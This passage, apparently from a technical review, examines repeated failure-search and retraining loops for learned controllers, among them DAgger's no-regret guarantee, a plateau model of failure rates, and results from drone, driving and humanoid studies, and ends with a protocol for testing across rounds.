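After the last round, the engineers keep whichever controller does best on validation data.

The method addresses compounding errors. A controller trained only on the expert's runs may make a mistake in a share ε of the situations the expert meets. When it drives itself for T steps, it can average up to T²ε mistakes, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. For a taxiing run of 16 steps with ε = 0.01, the limit is an average of 2.56 mistakes, compared with 0.16 if mistakes didn't compound.

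Let ℓᵢ(π) be the average loss of a controller π on the situations from round i, and let πᵢ be the controller that ran in that round. DAgger's guarantee rests on the inequality

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π) + γ

where γ shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds N grows. The left side is the average loss of the controllers on the situations they got themselves into. The first term on the right is the loss of the best single controller that anyone could have chosen afterwards, with all the data in hand. Methods with this property have "no regret" because, on average, hindsight would have improved them very little. If the best single controller has a loss of 0.02 and γ is 0.01, at least one controller in the sequence has a loss of 0.03 or less on the situations it causes.

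This is a strong result, but several of its assumptions are a problem for image-based repair:

- An expert must supply the correct command for every situation. On the taxiing task, the steering rule can do this from the true state, but only if the image shows that state.
- The loss must be strongly convex in the controller's parameters, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. This holds for some linear controllers but not for neural networks.
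- Some single controller must do well on all the data. Mislabelled images and hidden runway markings raise the lowest loss that any controller can reach.
- The guarantee covers the best controller in the sequence, which may not be the last one.
- It limits the average loss, so a rare but serious failure can remain.

The guarantee also applies only to the system that produced the situations, so if the controller runs in an image generator, it covers only driving in that generator. A failure search changes the data further because it selects unusual situations. The no-regret inequality still holds, since it allows the data to change in any way between rounds, but it then limits the loss on the images the search selects, not on ordinary runs.

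Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A linear controller computed the steering from a 25 × 19 colour image, and a human expert supplied the correct steering. Training on more of the expert's own laps didn't reduce the number of falls. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and didn't fall at all after 15. The loop converged in the sense that the falls stopped, but the test used a single track and a loss that satisfied the convexity assumption.

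Luo's group corrected driving models in simulation over two rounds, a process similar to DAgger but with neural networks. AutoVLA's collision rate fell from 74.9% to 13.5% in the first round and to 12.3% in the second, when the drop amounted to only two collisions in 163 runs. ReCogDrive's rate fell from 9.8% to 8.0% and then to 4.9%. Two rounds are too few to tell where either model would have levelled off.

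### A failure rate that levels off above zero

A simple model shows how a loop can keep finding and repairing failures without ever getting rid of them. Suppose each round removes a share r of the current failures and creates new failures on a share c of all inputs. If the failure rate after n rounds is fₙ, the next one is

fₙ₊₁ = (1 − r)fₙ + c

If each round removes a fraction r = 0.6 of existing failures and adds new failures at a rate of c = 1%, a failure rate of 10% falls to 0.4 × 10% + 1% = 5% after one round, 3% after two and 2.2% after three. The failure rate f approaches the level at which each round adds as many failures as it removes, where rf = c. This gives f = c/r = 1%/0.6, or about 1.7%.

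| Effect of each round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 60%, adds 1% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Removes 90%, adds 1% | 10% | 2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Removes 60%, adds 0.5% | 10% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

A more thorough repair lowers the failure rate faster, but halving the number of new failures leads to a lower final rate. The network is still changing at that final rate, because each round repairs failures on 1% of inputs and creates failures on a different 1%.

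In practice, r and c probably change between rounds. If new failures are a side effect of training on old ones, c may shrink as the search adds fewer images, and the rate could keep falling toward zero. If retraining fixes the easy failures first, r will drop and the rate will level off sooner.

In *Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation*, Roy, Smolka and colleagues (2020) repeated this kind of search and retraining until the results stopped improving. Their neural network steers each of seven simulated flying agents so that the group forms a V. Its input is 29 numbers, mainly the agents' positions and velocities, so the experiment has no images or generator artifacts. The expert it learns from is a slower central controller with access to the whole group's state.

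Counterexample-guided k-fold retraining tests the network from 10,000 random starting states. A run fails if the group hasn't formed a V after 50 steps. The expert then takes over from each of the first k states of every failed run, and its commands become new training data. In the smallest experiment, 1,493 runs failed at first, so with k = 10 the expert produced 14,930 new runs. After retraining, the researchers test the network on a new batch of 10,000 starts and stop when the success rate no longer rises.

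| Round | Smaller initial dataset, k = 10 | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 85.07% | 90.08% | 90.08% | 90.08% |
| 1 | 89.03% | 91.10% | 92.16% | 93.02% |
| 2 | 91.12% | 92.22% | 93.33% | 93.88% |
| 3 | 91.12% | 92.91% | 94.01% | 94.51% |
| 4 | – | 93.04% | 94.95% | 95.16% |
| 5 | – | 93.04% | 94.95% | 95.16% |

The best network still failed in nearly 5% of runs when the loop stopped. Chance could also trigger the stopping rule early, because the same network's success rate can easily differ by 0.3 percentage points between two batches of 10,000 runs. For the same reason, the gain from 92.91% to 93.04% may not be real. Every experiment ends with two identical success rates, which is odd because independent batches would rarely have exactly the same number of successes. The last test may have reused the same starting states, or the table may repeat the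 best result so far.

As a control, Roy and colleagues trained another network on about the same total amount of data, but without using failures to choose it. That network succeeded in 90.51% of runs, hardly better than the 90.08% before retraining, while the repaired network reached 95.16%. With 15 agents instead of the seven used in training, the control network succeeded in 74.72% of runs and the repaired network in 84.25%. The failed runs supplied more useful data, but they also supplied states that the network had reached by itself, which DAgger relies on. The control doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of choosing failures.

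The object-detection loop of Dreossi and colleagues didn't clearly level off. Finding enough failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. All four searches used random sampling, so the times roughly indicate the failure rate. The original detector failed on about 1% of random images. If each round needed the same number of failures and each image took the same time, the rate fell to about 0.4%, then 0.2%, and finally to about 0.1% or less. The drop was smaller if later rounds needed more failures, which they may have, because the number of added images was set as a share of the growing training set.

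Failures became rarer but not less severe. On each round's new failures, precision (the share of detections that were correct) was 69.6% for the original detector, 59.2% for the first-round detector and 53.1% for the second-round detector. The third round also undid a little of the earlier progress, as the best detector's precision on failures from the first search fell from 86.5% to 83.8%.

### Why an empty search doesn't prove a low failure rate

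Random tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate even when none of them fails. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a controller passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. The tests must be independent, so the 16 images of one taxiing run count as one test. They must also come from the conditions the claim covers, so tests on random latent codes can put an upper limit on the failure rate for the generator's images but not for a real runway.

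A search that finds no failures limits the failure rate less tightly than the same number of independent random tests would, because it chooses new images based on earlier ones. Suppose a search starts from 20 random latent codes and takes 500 small steps from each, testing 10,000 images without finding a failure. If these were independent tests, the failure rate would probably be below 0.03%. But only the 20 starting codes are independent draws, and the steps from each may have stayed in a small region of the latent space. The tests of those 20 codes show only that the rate is probably below 14%.

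Random testing gives a valid limit on the failure rate, but it can take a very large number of tests to find a rare failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used about 300,000 runs to train simulated humanoids to stay standing. The typical trained humanoid then fell once in about 110,000 runs. Even a random test with as many runs as the training would have had more than a 5% chance of finding no falls.

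To find such failures faster, they trained a network on records from earlier in training, when the humanoid fell more often. The network used the starting position and the stage of training to predict the probability of a fall. They then drew many random starting positions, ran the trained humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. This typically took 33 runs. On a simulated driving task, the method found a crash in 5 runs, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

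Their method can also estimate the failure rate, which an ordinary search can't. It tests riskier starting positions more often than random testing would, then gives failures there less weight to compensate. If it picks a position ten times as often, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. For the humanoid, estimating the rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took about 15,000 weighted runs, compared with 510,000 random runs. The estimate is reliable only if the method still tests every kind of failing position often enough.

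Each round of a repair loop produces the records this method needs: an older network and its failures. The same approach could rank combinations of aircraft state and latent code before running them, but it assumes that the new network fails in ways related to the older networks' failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the positions that had caused falls during training. This usually found a failure much faster than random testing, but it found none for one humanoid that could still fall from other positions.

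*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to retraining. It argues that progress stalls because evenly chosen scenarios contain fewer and fewer of the remaining failures. The system learns to predict risk from earlier outcomes, collects more of the risky scenarios and trains a specialist controller on them. The original controller stays frozen and handles ordinary situations, which limits forgetting. Compared with each task's baseline, the failure rate fell by 59% to 67% in walking and manipulation tasks, but by only 8% to 25% on benchmarks for vision-language-action models.

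### Failures that move along the route

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what happens to failures from one round to the next in *AeroRSI*. They train a simulated drone to follow written instructions using a forward and a downward camera. The images come from the AirSim simulator, and the failures come from ordinary flights along 7,611 training routes, not from a latent-space search.

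In each round, the drone flies all the training routes. The researchers then return the simulator to moments between 1 and 16 actions before a failure and try up to seven other actions. Four come from the controller itself, and three come from simple rules, such as climbing or steering away from obstacles. The current controller takes over again after each of these actions. An action becomes a training label only if the drone then gets safely past the original point of failure in both of two attempts. The retraining data also includes ordinary states, labelled with the controller's own output, and, from the second round on, repairs from the previous round.

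Labels from the three rules raised the success rate by 15.2 points when they had passed this check, but by only 2.8 points when they were chosen at random. Using the obstacle-avoidance rule's action as the label without checking it lowered the success rate by 6.6 points.

The table gives results on 3,005 test routes, except for the two columns for particular environments.

| Round | Success | Success in familiar environments | Success in new environments | Collisions | Ran out of time | Median peak altitude |
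|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 46.4% | 48.4% | 36.9% | 38.6% | 1.2% | 10.0 m |
| 1 | 57.6% | 62.6% | 43.4% | 29.5% | 2.8% | 15.6 m |
| 2 | 66.0% | 73.9% | 45.8% | 21.3% | 5.0% | 29.1 m |
| 3 | 67.5% | 75.3% | 46.2% | 19.1% | 6.8% | 36.2 m |

The last gain is small enough to be noise, because the overall success rate can differ by up to two points when the same controller flies the routes twice. In new environments, most of the gain came in the first round. The method may not have reached its limit, because when Wu and colleagues started from a stronger controller, the third round still raised success from 66.2% to 69.9%.

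The share of selected moments for which the loop found a working repair also fell, from 43.8% in the first round to 34.3% in the third, when the drone still failed on about 29% of its training routes.

Later controllers mostly retained the old repairs, so forgetting doesn't explain why the drone kept failing. Wu's group had later controllers fly on from 1,048 first-round repairs. The repairs worked in 87% to 89% of cases, compared with 81.5% when the original controller tried again. Leaving the old repairs out of the second round's training data lowered the success rate by only 0.3 points.

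After retraining, the drone tended to fail at different points on the route. On routes where both the original controller and the first-round controller failed, their failure points were a median of 40 metres apart. Between the first and second rounds, the median was 28 metres. When the same controller flew the same routes twice, it was 13 metres. Each flight ends at its first failure, so a problem farther along the route can't be found until retraining gets the drone that far. Some failures that appear new in the plateau model may therefore be old ones that the controller had never reached. The same could happen on the runway, where a simulated run ends once the aircraft leaves the pavement.

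There is good reason to search again after every round. Two rounds of training, with new repairs collected in between, gave a success rate of 66.0%. Collecting twice as many repairs from the original controller and training once gave 63.0%, and training again on the first round's repairs gave only 60.3%.

The rise in altitude could mean that the drone had just learned to fly over obstacles rather than avoid them. Wu and colleagues tested this on 999 routes by preventing the drone from climbing more than 15 metres above its starting point. Three rounds raised success from 50.2% to 66.4% without the limit and from 36.4% to 49.7% with it, so about four fifths of the gain remained (13.2 points out of 16.2). But the limit lowered the retrained drone's success rate by 16.7 points, so a drone that has to stay low would do much worse than in the headline results.

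### Several rounds with camera images and latent codes

Luo and colleagues ran five rounds on fixed images, and most of the gain also came early. The share of test scenes that ReCogDrive drove without a collision rose from 39.0% to 66.7% in the first round, then to 70.8%, 75.1%, 74.6% and 76.5%. AutoVLA's share rose from 26.1% to 57.8% over four rounds and was 57.9% after the fifth.

Progress wasn't always steady. When the same group trained ReCogDrive to stop at stop signs, it stopped correctly in 42.2% of tests after one round and 65.9% after two, but only 45.7% after three. A fourth round raised the rate to 66.7%. An engineer who stopped after the third round and kept the latest model would have had a success rate about 20 percentage points below the second round's.

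Running several rounds didn't help by itself. When Luo's group divided new scenes evenly among the difficulty levels, ReCogDrive's collision-free share was 69.1% after training in rounds and 69.5% after training on the same data in one stage, for the same number of steps. Allocating the scenes according to failure rates measured once, after the first round, gave 72.3%, and updating those rates every round gave 75.1%. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance, but their order is what one would expect if the failures change from round to round.

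No published study seems to search a fixed image generator's latent space, retrain a camera-based controller and report the failure rate after each of several rounds. The closest is Ren and Majumdar's pendulum experiment, which alternated between searching and retraining for 30 rounds. Its main comparisons are between finished controllers, so they don't show whether failures became harder to find. Ren and Majumdar also updated the image generator, an autoencoder, in every round. A steady failure rate would therefore have been hard to interpret, because the controller could have been improving while the generator was producing harder images.

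Latent-space loops could level off earlier than the simulator loops above. As the controller improves, more of the failures the search finds come from generator errors, and training on those errors can create new failures on real images. In the plateau model, r would fall and c would rise. This is reasonable to expect, but nobody appears to have measured it.

### A protocol for repeated rounds

A study of repeated rounds would need three separate tests, because each detects a problem that the others can miss.

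Engineers should archive every confirmed failure with its starting state, latent codes and correct labels, and keep a random half of the archive out of all training. Running each new controller on that half measures whether repairs last. Archived entries should not change, so that results from different rounds are comparable. A perfect score would show that the controller handles the known failures, but not that few others exist.

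Every round should include a new search for training images, run against the newest controller with the same budget and new random starting codes. Older failures can guide part of the search, but some of the budget should go to unguided exploration because retraining can move failures to other parts of the latent space. Engineers should also test a fixed number of random latent codes in each round to measure the controller's failure rate in the generator. With 3,000 random runs, a drop from 3% to 2.2% would be close to the smallest change they could reliably detect.

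Engineers need a real test set that they don't use for any decision, including choosing images, setting the mixing share, picking the best round and deciding when to stop. They need a second set of real images or runs for those decisions. Luo and colleagues follow this design in simulation, with 20 scenes for choosing between models and another 20, from different recordings, for the final test.

Using the final test only once also keeps the 3/n limit valid. A controller that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If engineers test a new controller with that failure rate after each round and stop at the first one that passes, the chance of a pass within ten rounds is about 40%.

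The loop can stop when the failure rate on random latent codes has not clearly dropped for two or three rounds. Engineers should then keep the controller that did best on the real data reserved for decisions, which may not be the latest one. If the failure rate on generated images is still falling but performance on that real data has stopped improving, further rounds are probably fitting the controller to the generator, and collecting new real images would be a better use of time.
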